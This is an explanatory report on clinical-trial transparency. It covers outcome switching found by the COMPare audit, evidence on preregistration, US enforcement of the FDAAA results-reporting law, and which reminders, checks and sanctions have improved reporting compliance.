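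All five were on a list of journals endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT tells researchers to report every outcome they specified in advance, and to declare and explain any change they made after the trial began. The team used it as the standard and worked through each trial in the same way:

1. One researcher collected the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and any protocol.
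2. The researcher looked for the outcomes as they stood before the trial began. The preferred source was a protocol from before that date, or a later one with a log of changes. If neither was public, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the start.
3. The researcher listed every outcome in the plan and searched the paper and appendices for each one, noting any that had moved between primary and secondary. The researcher also listed outcomes that were in the paper but not in the plan.
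4. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic then repeated the whole extraction at a team meeting.
5. If there was an undeclared discrepancy, the team wrote to the journal. The letter stated the discrepancies and said nothing about motives or whether they affected the conclusions. The team put its working sheets online so that anyone could contest them.

If researchers declared a change in their paper, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, even if the reason for the change was poor. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

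Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. The researchers omitted 19 of the 97 primary outcomes they had specified and reported four only as secondary. They also omitted 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes they had specified. They added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and disclosed only 14% of all the outcomes they added as new.

The 87% is not comparable with the "about a third" from other studies, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome, which is a much more serious failure. Reporting also differed between journals. In the *New England Journal*, researchers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes but fewer than half of the secondary ones.

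### What editors and researchers objected

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, and several editors disputed the project's whole approach. Editors at *Annals* argued that researchers often find flaws in their original plans, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They thought a discrepancy needed no correction if it didn't change the interpretation of the trial. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes, provided they tell readers. They accepted that many discrepancies would not change a trial's conclusions, but argued that editors who tolerate the harmless ones make it easier for researchers to misrepresent their results.

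Editors also disagreed about which document contained the real plan. *Annals* said it relied mainly on protocols because registry entries were often vague, wrong or out of date. *JAMA* said inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. The Oxford team said it preferred protocols too, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one from before the trial began. When the team asked for one of those trials' protocols, which the journal had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. For another trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time. The team wanted researchers to keep one consistent set of outcomes, because those with several can choose whichever suits the results.

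The *New England Journal* denied that it had ever required researchers to comply with CONSORT. It also said that it lacked the space to print every outcome, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and protocol. The claim about space is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of unplanned outcomes that the journals printed. Few readers will make the comparison themselves, because it can take up to seven hours for one trial.

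Some of the dispute was about facts. *Annals* editors wrongly described the method as a search for exact word matches. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six alleged errors in the team's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the editors were wrong about all six and had, for instance, confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team acknowledged two mistakes of its own among 756 discrepancies. It was a party to the dispute it was judging, but it had published the correspondence and working sheets, so others could check its conclusions.

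The researchers who ran the trials also objected, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed their responses in a 2019 companion paper. Twenty teams replied to the published letters. Some said they had no motive to mislead, or described how hard a large trial is to run. One team blamed the word limit for its failure to report two of three primary outcomes fully, but it reported 16 outcomes that were not in the plan. Another said it had explained in its paper that pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the paper called it a "co-primary outcome".

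Two of the objections are stronger. In one trial, researchers measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and the Oxford team counted 21 unplanned outcomes because it treated each scale at each time point as a separate outcome. The researchers thought this exaggerated the problem. CONSORT supports the team's way of counting, and researchers who can choose among seven time points do have more chances of a false positive. But these researchers reported all the time points in a table. A high count of unplanned outcomes does not by itself show that anyone selected the favorable ones.

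The researchers who ran PATHWAY-2, a trial of treatments for high blood pressure, raised the other objection. They said they had settled their outcomes before they locked the data and learned which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial starts. Both points are reasonable. Researchers who don't know how the treatment groups compare can't choose an outcome because it favours one of them, so the false-positive calculation for 20 outcomes does not apply. But readers have to take the researchers' word for what they knew at the time, and the outcomes listed in several of this trial's documents did not match. A sentence in the paper explaining the change and giving its date would have let readers judge for themselves.

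Only eight of the 58 teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or further questionable claims. In one of the clearer replies, a team said it had mistakenly left a planned outcome, assisted vaginal delivery, out of its analysis. Goldacre and colleagues could not tell how many of the others misunderstood the rules and how many were defending their reputations. They suggest that some were in between and had little wish to understand rules that would have shown they were at fault.

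### Whether registration changed the results of heart trials

Researchers may depart from their plans quite often and still have less freedom than they would without one. The best-known evidence for this comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015). *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, 30 of which appeared before 2000 and 25 in 2000 or later. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded the trials, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year.

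Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%). A difference this large would arise about once in 2,000 times if the true success rate had stayed the same. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before their results came out.

Kaplan and Irvin's explanation is that researchers could no longer pick the measure that had worked. They found support for this in the later trials, since 12 of the 25 had a significant positive result on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, nearly half of the later trials might have looked successful, not far from the rate before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

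Many other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin tested several of them:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective existing ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo. But the share using a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%.
- Less industry involvement might have made positive results rarer. In fact, 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or free drugs.
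- Journals might have become more willing to publish failures. NHLBI had found that 97% of its large trials reached publication, so there were few unpublished failures to begin with.
- The supply of good new drugs might have dried up. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied and the US drug regulator had approved.

The study could not rule out better medical care as an explanation. If patients in both groups already receive good treatment, a new drug has less room to help. NHLBI had also become more closely involved in designing its trials, and it may have chosen to fund questions whose answers were more uncertain.

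The later trials also tended to measure outcomes that are harder to improve, but this explains little of the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit. A drug can lower blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Yet even among trials that measured death or illness directly, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

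Trial size may have contributed to the decline. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Their results tended to be less favourable than those of the smaller trials that preceded them. If NHLBI's later trials were bigger than its earlier ones, the share with favourable results would have fallen somewhat even without registration, though perhaps not to 8%.

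Deaths from any cause provide another check, because researchers have less freedom in how they count them. Five of the 19 earlier trials large enough to test the effect on deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that better background care or weaker treatments account for part of the fall in positive results, since researchers cannot easily produce a reduction in total deaths by choosing a different measure.

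The timing also weakens the case that registering trials in advance caused the change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov launched. Their researchers could not have registered there at the outset, so registration can only have committed them to outcomes they entered partway through. Every later trial was registered there before publication and no earlier one was, so there are no registered and unregistered trials from the same years to compare. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show that registration caused the change. The 12 trials with a positive result on another measure make it likely that naming a primary outcome contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say by how much.

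### How much detail a plan needs

Registering a study does little to limit researchers if the plan leaves the important choices open. In the *BMJ* paper on cohort studies, a complete description of a primary outcome had four parts: what the researchers would measure, how they would express the result for each patient, how they would summarise it for each group, and when. Only 30 of the 124 registry entries (24%) had all four. Researchers also often depart from their planned analysis. In the 2023 synthesis, an estimated 19% to 52% of studies had a published analysis that differed from the plan.

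In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomized experiments published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers adjust an analysis until it becomes significant, or journals prefer significant results, too many published results will fall just past the usual cut-off for significance and too few just short of it. They found no meaningful difference in this pattern between registered and unregistered experiments. But experiments with a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out the statistical tests as well as the outcomes, showed significantly less sign of such adjustment.

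Economists choose whether to write a detailed plan, and those who do may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the plans made the difference. It is some evidence that a dated public entry is not enough by itself, as were the uninformative entries that journal editors complained about in 2005.

But detailed plans are also easier to break. Psychologists began to preregister many of their studies in the 2010s, and *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 early examples from articles that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two kept to their plans entirely. In the other 25, the researchers departed from the plan, most often in the sample size, the rules for excluding participants or the statistical analysis. They disclosed every departure in one study, some in 15 and none in nine.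 The badge meant that a plan existed, but readers who didn't open the plan could easily have assumed that the researchers had followed it.

The sample is small and comes from a time when most psychologists were new to preregistration. The 2023 synthesis suggests that discrepancies in primary outcomes may be more common outside medicine, but it included too few studies from other fields to be sure.

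### Declared amendments and silent switches

Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. Equipment fails, patients drop out faster than expected, or another team shows that a questionnaire doesn't measure what researchers thought it did. Keeping the original outcome in such cases would make the trial worse. Chan and colleagues, like Goldacre and colleagues, accept that some of the changes they found may have been justified, but object that readers had no way of knowing which ones.

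A proper amendment states what changed, when, and why. The date is especially useful because it helps readers judge whether the researchers had already seen results. Suppose a team replaces a six-month measurement with a twelve-month one. If the team switched before anyone knew how the treatment groups compared, and because a new study showed that the drug works slowly, the twelve-month result deserves nearly as much trust as one planned from the start. If it switched after seeing a disappointing six-month result, the new result is only suggestive and needs another trial. If the team doesn't disclose the change, readers will assume that the twelve-month result came from a single planned test.

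Researchers who study outcome switching have also changed their own plans. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes after their study had begun and said so in the paper. They wanted figures comparable with an earlier review, and some editors had told them that protocols were more reliable than registries. The 2023 synthesis also changed its protocol and published a list of the changes. Both explanations were very short, so word limits don't easily explain why other researchers leave their changes unreported.

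Researchers nonetheless usually don't disclose their changes. In the 2023 synthesis, the estimated share of studies with an outcome discrepancy that disclosed one was between 4% and 19%. Disclosure would remove most of the harm and take almost no effort, and CONSORT and the registries' own rules generally allow researchers to make a change and explain it. The low disclosure rate is therefore stronger evidence of weak compliance than the switching rate, which includes changes that any sensible researcher would have made.

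Researchers can update a registry entry without telling readers of the paper that the plan changed. After receiving letters from the Oxford team, three groups of researchers said their mistake had been failing to update the registry to match what they later reported. If they had updated it, the latest version of the entry would have matched the paper, and only readers who opened an older version would have found the discrepancy.

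## What happened when trial reporting was required by law but seldom enforced

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) lets the US government fine a sponsor for each day a trial's results remain overdue after a formal warning. As of July 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had not fined anyone under the law. Sponsors had nonetheless posted results, though often late, for about 70% of the trials that the law very probably covers.

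### Who must report, and by when

The duty falls on a "responsible party", which is the sponsor unless it passes the role to the trial's lead investigator. In its guide *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding says the duty covers controlled trials of drugs, biological products and devices, except phase 1 trials (the first, small tests in people) and small studies of whether a device is workable. The trial must also have a link to the United States, such as a site there or FDA permission to test an experimental product. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside these limits, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

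The one-year deadline runs from the primary completion date, the day researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome, so the sponsor can't wait for longer follow-up to end. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) points out that the sponsor must report failures as well as successes, even if the product never reaches the market. A journal article doesn't satisfy the law, because the registry requires results in its own standard tables.

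A company that is still developing an unapproved product, or seeking approval for a new use of an approved one, can lawfully delay reporting results for up to two more years if it certifies this before the deadline. Other sponsors can request extra time for good cause, such as a natural disaster at a trial site, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances. Outsiders who count violations therefore can't assume that every trial with no results after a year broke the law.

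### The steps from a reminder to a fine

The FDA's first formal step is to send the responsible party a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, a letter stating that results appear to be missing. The FDA wrote one to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, on March 17, 2026, about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the submission. The FDA asked the company to submit any results that were due and to reply within 30 days, after which it would examine the trial further.

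If the agency then decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a Notice of Noncompliance, which it lists publicly. The sponsor has 30 days to correct the violation before daily fines can begin. FDAAA set the maximum at $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day past the 30-day deadline. The federal health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) raised both figures to $15,107. A sponsor that ignored a Notice for a year past the deadline could owe about $5.5 million.

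Daily fines start only after the FDA sends the Notice, so a sponsor can be ten years late and owe none if the FDA never sends one. Ben Goldacre, who led the COMPare project, also devised the FDAAA Trials Tracker, a public website that lists overdue trials and the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the website calculates these fines as if the FDA had notified every sponsor the day after the deadline, so its totals are the most the government could have collected.

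In 2026 the FDA added an informal reminder before the Pre-Notice. It carries no finding that anyone has broken the law.

### How many sponsors reported

The main counts differ in how they treat late and missing results, and in which trials they cover. Anderson and colleagues, in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), examined trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to fall under the law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in a 2020 *Lancet* paper, examined trials whose results were due by September 2019, after new regulations had made it clearer which trials the law covered. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at completed or terminated trials of drugs already on the market. Steinbrook (2023), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, gave the tracker's total for October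 2023. The FDA (2026) published its own internal analysis.

| Count | Trials | Results within a year | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13% | 38% by September 2013 |
| *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* | 300 | 9% | 68% by July 2018 |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 41% | 64% by September 2019 |
| Trials Tracker, from Steinbrook | 19,429 | Not given | 78% by October 2023 |
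| FDA | Not given | Not given | 70% by early 2026 |

DeVito and colleagues counted 2,487 trials whose sponsors missed the deadline. By the time of the study, sponsors had posted results for 964 of these but not for the other 1,523. The postapproval trials show the same pattern more strongly. Sponsors reported only 27 of the 300 within a year, but eventually reported 204, typically 16 months after completion. The other 96 had gone without results for a median of 35 months, so most were long overdue.

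Reporting has probably improved since the first years of the law, but by less than the rise from 38% to 70% or more suggests. Many early trials tested products the FDA had not approved, and their sponsors often had no duty to report results at the time. The share of trials with results also rises as sponsors report old trials late, even if they report new ones no sooner than before.

The fall from 78% to 70% does not show that compliance got worse after 2023 either. The registry does not publish which trials the law covers, so the tracker has to infer this from other fields, whereas the FDA can consult confidential files. The tracker also allows every sponsor that certified a delay the full two years. King & Spalding note that the FDA did not disclose what period its analysis covered or how many of the trials tested drugs and how many tested devices. The firm takes the "more than 3,000" trials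 in the agency's announcement to be the 29.6% without results. If the firm is right, the FDA examined only about 10,000 trials, roughly half as many as the tracker followed in 2023.

### How rarely the FDA acted

According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, the FDA sent 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 18 a year. It issued the first public Notice of Noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma on April 27, 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed FDAAA. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight Notices and no fines.

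For six of the eight, the page also lists a later letter, sent between three and a half and ten months after the Notice. The FDA wrote to the FADOI Foundation in Rome that the foundation appeared to have addressed the issues. The sponsors may have posted their results well before the letters arrived, but the agency did not fine any of them for the years their results were overdue.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, including some that taxpayers had helped to fund. That was more than ten times as many trials as its Pre-Notices had covered in thirteen years. Some recipients may have submitted results but failed to complete the registry's quality checks. The agency asked for voluntary compliance and said it might consider regulatory action later. It does not appear to have published a count of the results that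 followed.

The FDA has since sent further noncompliance letters to at least two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, both in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay had received its Pre-Notice in March, so the October letter was presumably a formal Notice. If so, the agency took about seven months to move from the first step to the second, in a case where the company had already entered results in the system.

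### Why the agency held back

In February 2023 a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, more than it had sent in its whole history. UAEM also asked it to publish the letters and to fine sponsors that ignored a Notice. In its reply, which is the fullest public defence of its record, the FDA (2024) agreed to publish the letters but refused the other two requests.

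Part of that defence concerns resources. No software can reliably tell whether the law covers a trial, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. The same staff budget also pays for other work, such as following up inspections. Imposing a fine takes much more effort, even though the penalty starts at only about $15,000. The FDA must prove the violation, gather evidence and choose witnesses before it files a case. The sponsor can then demand a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court.

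The work required for enforcement explains the lack of fines better than it explains why the FDA sent so few Pre-Notice letters. A Pre-Notice requires a manual check but no witnesses or hearing, and the agency called Pre-Notices "very effective". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* that after 57 of the early Pre-Notices, sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit missing information. The FDA could have sent more of these letters without pursuing any penalty cases.

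The FDA also prefers voluntary compliance on principle, and believed that sponsors were complying. Between 2017, when the new regulations took effect, and October 2023, it carried out more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators and found few violations of the registry rules. It later found that 29.6% of trials had no results, which suggests that the inspections were unrepresentative. The sponsors it inspects may be unusually well organised, or may tidy up their records before an inspection.

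The FDA and UAEM also disagreed about which trials matter most. The agency prioritizes products it has not approved, because doctors can already read an approved drug's label and the FDA's published reviews of it. UAEM wanted it to start with approved products, especially widely used ones. The FDA's policy does more to fill complete gaps in the public record, but patients are now taking the approved drugs whose trial results are missing.

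Divided responsibility may be another reason the law was seldom enforced. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, runs the registry, while the FDA has the main power to enforce the law. NIH can withhold grants from researchers who fail to report, and it keeps a "Problems List" of delinquent parties that it may share with the FDA, according to UAEM. Each agency can therefore leave a difficult case to the other, although the FDA says the two coordinate on trials that NIH funds.

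The pattern of compliance fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that Anderson and DeVito found lower reporting rates among trials funded by NIH and other government bodies than among industry-funded trials. A university researcher with no product to sell has little reason to worry about the FDA. The threat of losing a grant should matter more, but NIH would have to make that threat.

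### Why most sponsors reported anyway

When the FDA announced the reminders, its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Two lawyers who advise sponsors gave a more forgiving explanation in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). They said sponsors often don't know they must report results, forget the deadline amid a trial's other work, or think mainly about publishing in a journal.

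The lawyers' account probably explains much of the missing reporting. Companies have the strongest financial reason to hide a failed trial, yet they report more often than universities do. DeVito and colleagues also found that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. Large sponsors are more likely to employ someone to track deadlines. Some results may still have gone unreported because they were bad, but we can't tell how many from overall reporting rates.

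Companies also have reasons to report besides FDAAA's fines. A company applying to sell a drug must certify to the FDA that it has met the registry requirements, when it badly wants the agency's goodwill. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Companies had posted results for only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, but for all 41 later trials.

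The registry had no section for results until 2008, which accounts for some of that increase. But journal publication changed too. Of 29 earlier trials that did not clearly favour the drug, 10 never appeared in a journal and 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials under the law appeared in a journal, only one with a misleading interpretation. The sample is very small, but this is the best sign that the duty changed what doctors could read.

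Sponsors also seem to comply well when the FDA asks for studies as it approves a drug. According to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results. The FDA can enforce some of these requests with fines of up to $377,701 per violation, about 25 times the initial fine for missing registry results, and the companies already have a product to protect.

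The European Union introduced a similar rule but no EU-wide fine for breaking it. The European Commission required sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within a year of a trial's end, with a final deadline of December 2016 for older trials. In a 2018 *BMJ* paper, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were due. The rate was 68% for companies but only 11% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. DeVito and colleagues found a higher overall rate of 64% in the United States a year later, but the two registers cover different kinds of trial, and the European one contained many errors and contradictory entries.

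Trials that no law requires anyone to report give a rough idea of what sponsors would do without a law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 these universities had not posted results for about 90% of their due trials on the US registry. By the tracker's count, FDAAA covered only four of the unreported trials. The universities may have published some of the others in journals. American academics have a firmer duty to report, and they do better. NIH requires everyone it funds to post results, whether or not FDAAA applies, and about half of NIH-funded trials met their deadlines between 2019 and 2022, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. Since academics are the group least exposed to the FDA, the difference suggests that a duty to report can raise reporting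 considerably even when fines are unlikely, though a great many results are still late or missing.

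## Which checks and sanctions improved compliance in medical research

Journals, funders, regulators and outside critics have tried ways other than fines to make researchers report what they planned to measure, from sending a polite email to refusing to publish. Several of these got more trials registered or more results posted. Attempts to stop researchers from switching outcomes have mostly failed, although there have been fewer of them and they were more weakly enforced.

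### Reminders

Maruani and colleagues (2014) ran the best test of email reminders, the cheapest method. They took 379 trials of treatments already on the market, each with at least one site in the United States, chose about half at random, and emailed the people responsible for reporting those trials. The email looked like a survey asking why the results were missing, but its purpose was to remind recipients of their legal duty. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014), 19% of the trials in the email group had results on the registry after three months, compared with 13% of the others. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%.

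The gap at three months could easily be due to chance. If the email had no effect, a gap as large as the one at six months would arise only about once in 70 times. Because the trials were assigned at random, the email is the most likely cause. The true gain at six months was probably between 2 and 18 percentage points. About three-quarters of the reminded trials still had no results by then.

Reminders can also get researchers to register their studies. The German trial registry held hundreds of entries that researchers had begun and never finished. For a master's thesis, Lisa Bieselt randomly divided 756 of these entries into three groups. Researchers in the first group received an email about the harm of leaving a study unregistered, those in the second received an encouraging email, and those in the third received nothing. The campaign group TranspariMED reports in *New study suggests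 that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* that both emails led researchers to complete more registrations within five weeks, and that the difference between the two emails was small enough to be chance.

Reminders have had less effect in economics, where researchers also register experiments but no law requires them to report the results. *Improving Results Reporting in RCT Registries* (Cavanagh, Kopper and Vilhuber, 2025) covers 4,481 experiments in the American Economic Association's registry that had passed their end date and still had blank fields. Every team was sent up to four reminders. Some reminders listed the blank fields, and others offered a lottery entry to teams that filled in everything. Teams that got the standard reminder filled in an average of 7.6% of the main fields, and neither addition changed that figure by much more than a percentage point. About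 two-thirds of recipients opened the standard email, but only a tenth visited the page where they could add results. Because every team was sent reminders, the study can't measure the effect of a reminder by itself.

Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, studied 317 economics experiments registered between 2015 and 2017 and included a group that received nothing. Eight or nine years later, results were available for only 42% of the hypotheses. An email with a blank form had almost no effect on that share. A form that the team had already filled in, showing each registered hypothesis beside the closest result they could find, raised it by about 6 percentage points. Offering 30 hours of a research assistant's time, or $1,500, did not raise it further.

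Only 2.5 of the 6 points gained with the pre-filled form came from results that had not been available before. The rest were already in the papers, but the team had overlooked them or thought they didn't match the plan. But about three-quarters of the researchers who received the pre-filled form with no offer of help replied, compared with half of those who received the blank one, and many explained that they had never run the experiment or collected the data.

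*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2025) tested individual feedback at the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. Researchers there sent 92 investigators a one-page assessment of each of their trials, 155 in total, with instructions for fixing what was missing. Over the next year, investigators added links to published papers in the registry entries of six trials and posted summary results for one. The study had no comparison group, but so few changes suggest that the feedback had little effect. Most of the investigators who answered a survey liked the material. Eighteen sent corrections to their report cards, but only five of these were valid, and some of the others had misunderstood what the transparency practices required.

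The Berlin trials had ended between 2014 and 2017, at least four years before the cards arrived, and the staff who knew the data may have left by then. That delay is one possible reason the American emails worked better. Another is the legal duty, since Maruani and colleagues could tell recipients that they were breaking federal law. No one has compared the effect of the same email with and without a legal duty.

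Sending reminders on a large scale is also hard for outsiders, because ClinicalTrials.gov removes contact details once a trial is complete. Franzen and colleagues had to search old versions of registry entries to find addresses. The registry's staff have the addresses and could send reminders at little cost.

### Checks during peer review

Before a journal publishes a trial, it sends the manuscript to outside experts for review. These reviewers are well placed to catch a switched outcome because the researchers can still correct the paper. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed researchers who had published trials and people who reviewed for three medical journals. Of the 676 who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, only 232 (34%) said they had checked the registry.

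The true share is probably lower, because only 37.5% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who care about registration were more likely to reply. Of the reviewers who checked, 89% said they had mentioned discrepancies in their comments. But only 46, or 7% of all the recent reviewers, advised the editor not to accept the paper.

Reviewers who hadn't checked the registry gave mostly practical reasons. A third said the manuscript had no registration number, another third lacked time, and a quarter thought registry information wasn't useful. Thirteen assumed the journal had already checked. Hardly anyone thought reviewers should confirm that a trial was registered, and opinion was split on who should compare the registered outcomes with the paper. Among those who wanted reviewers to check, 63% thought a direct link to the registry entry would help and 51% favoured sending a summary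 of the entry with the manuscript.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested that summary in a later randomized trial, PRE-REPORT, which covered 419 manuscripts at 13 medical journals. Every journal began with its usual practice, then switched, in random order, to sending reviewers a data sheet with the date of registration, the date the first patient enrolled, and the primary outcome as registered at that time. Reviewers didn't know that a study was under way. Two assessors, who didn't know which reviewers had received the sheet, then compared the published papers with the registry.

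The data sheets made no detectable difference. Under the usual practice, 40 of 105 papers (38%) reported a primary outcome that matched a clear one registered in advance, compared with 27 of 68 (40%) with the sheet. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the sheet lowered the match rate by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

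Reviewers also had only partial control over the measure of success. If researchers registered a trial after it began, no revision of the paper could give it an outcome registered in advance, and only rejection would have kept it out of the count. The conference abstract by Jones, Adams and colleagues, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, reports that researchers registered 49 of the 173 published trials late and seven not at all. Of the 117 registered in time, 67 (57%) reported an outcome that matched the registered one. A reviewer with the data sheet might have helped with the other 50, where the registered outcome was unclear or the paper reported a different one.

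*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* tested a similar idea in two more randomized trials. In one, journals emailed reviewers the ten most important and most poorly reported items from CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting trials. The published papers were no more complete as a result. Better information doesn't change the fact that reviewers are unpaid, only advise, and face no penalty for missing a discrepancy.

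### Refusing to publish unregistered trials

Editors have much more power than reviewers because researchers need publications for their careers. The leading journals' editors used that power in their 2005 registration rule, which gave trials already under way until September 13 of that year to register.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, counted its entries before and after that deadline. Between May and October, the number of registered studies rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. This was not a randomized experiment, but few other explanations fit such an abrupt increase, and Congress didn't pass FDAAA until two years later.

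The quality of the entries improved less. The share of industry trials with a meaningless drug name such as "investigational drug" fell from 10% to 2% after the registry's staff and the editors complained about such names. But of the 2,670 studies that companies registered in those months, 24% left the primary outcome field blank. Researchers had done enough to satisfy the editors, who at first checked mainly whether an entry existed.

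Registering on time took much longer to become normal. German university hospitals registered 33% of the trials they began in 2006 before the start date, and 75% of those they began in 2018, according to *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*. These figures cover only trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but the German registry showed a similar rise. Governments, funders and ethics committees also began to ask for registration over those twelve years, so the rise can't be attributed to journals alone.

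The 2005 rule also depends on how strictly editors apply it. Almost a third of the trials published by the 13 journals in PRE-REPORT would have failed it. These journals accepted 47% of the trials registered in advance, 36% of those registered late and 21% of those never registered. Registering in time may have helped researchers get published, or careful researchers may have been more likely both to register in time and to write better papers.

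### Holding back money

The Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for trials and reviews of treatments used in Britain's National Health Service, withholds part of each grant until the researchers submit their final report. It also publishes the full report in its own journal, whatever the findings.

Turner, Wright and colleagues (2013) followed up 628 of the programme's projects whose reports were due by December 2011. The journal had published 582 of them (93%) and expected to publish 19 more. Of the projects commissioned after 2002, 98% had a report published or on the way. Only two of the 628 teams had submitted no report. Most of the other missing reports were from discontinued studies or had been drafted but not published.

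This is one of the highest reporting rates found in medicine, but there was no comparison group, and money is only part of the explanation. A guaranteed place to publish removes a common excuse, since researchers with a disappointing result often say that no journal would want it. The programme's staff also chase late reports. No one has separated these effects, and the count includes every report that appeared, whether or not its outcomes were those in the original plan.

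NIH can also withhold grants but has made little use of that power. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, wrote that the agency had "historically declined to take any enforcement action on its own". One difference is that the British programme pays the last instalment only when the report arrives, so researchers who don't report go without the money automatically, whereas NIH keeps paying unless it decides to punish a particular university.

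A funder's rules may still raise reporting without that threat. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the registry for 46% of trials linked to seven universities, and cites a figure of 77% for trials that FDAAA or NIH requires sponsors to report. The two groups differ in many ways, including the number of company sponsors, so the law and the NIH policy may explain only part of the gap.

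### Official warnings

The FDA seldom sent Pre-Notices, its first formal warnings, but the recipients nearly always responded. Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom-of-information request to obtain all the Pre-Notices the agency issued from 2013 to April 2021. Fifty-seven concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of those recipients had supplied the missing results, and half of those who did so after the letter did so within about three weeks.

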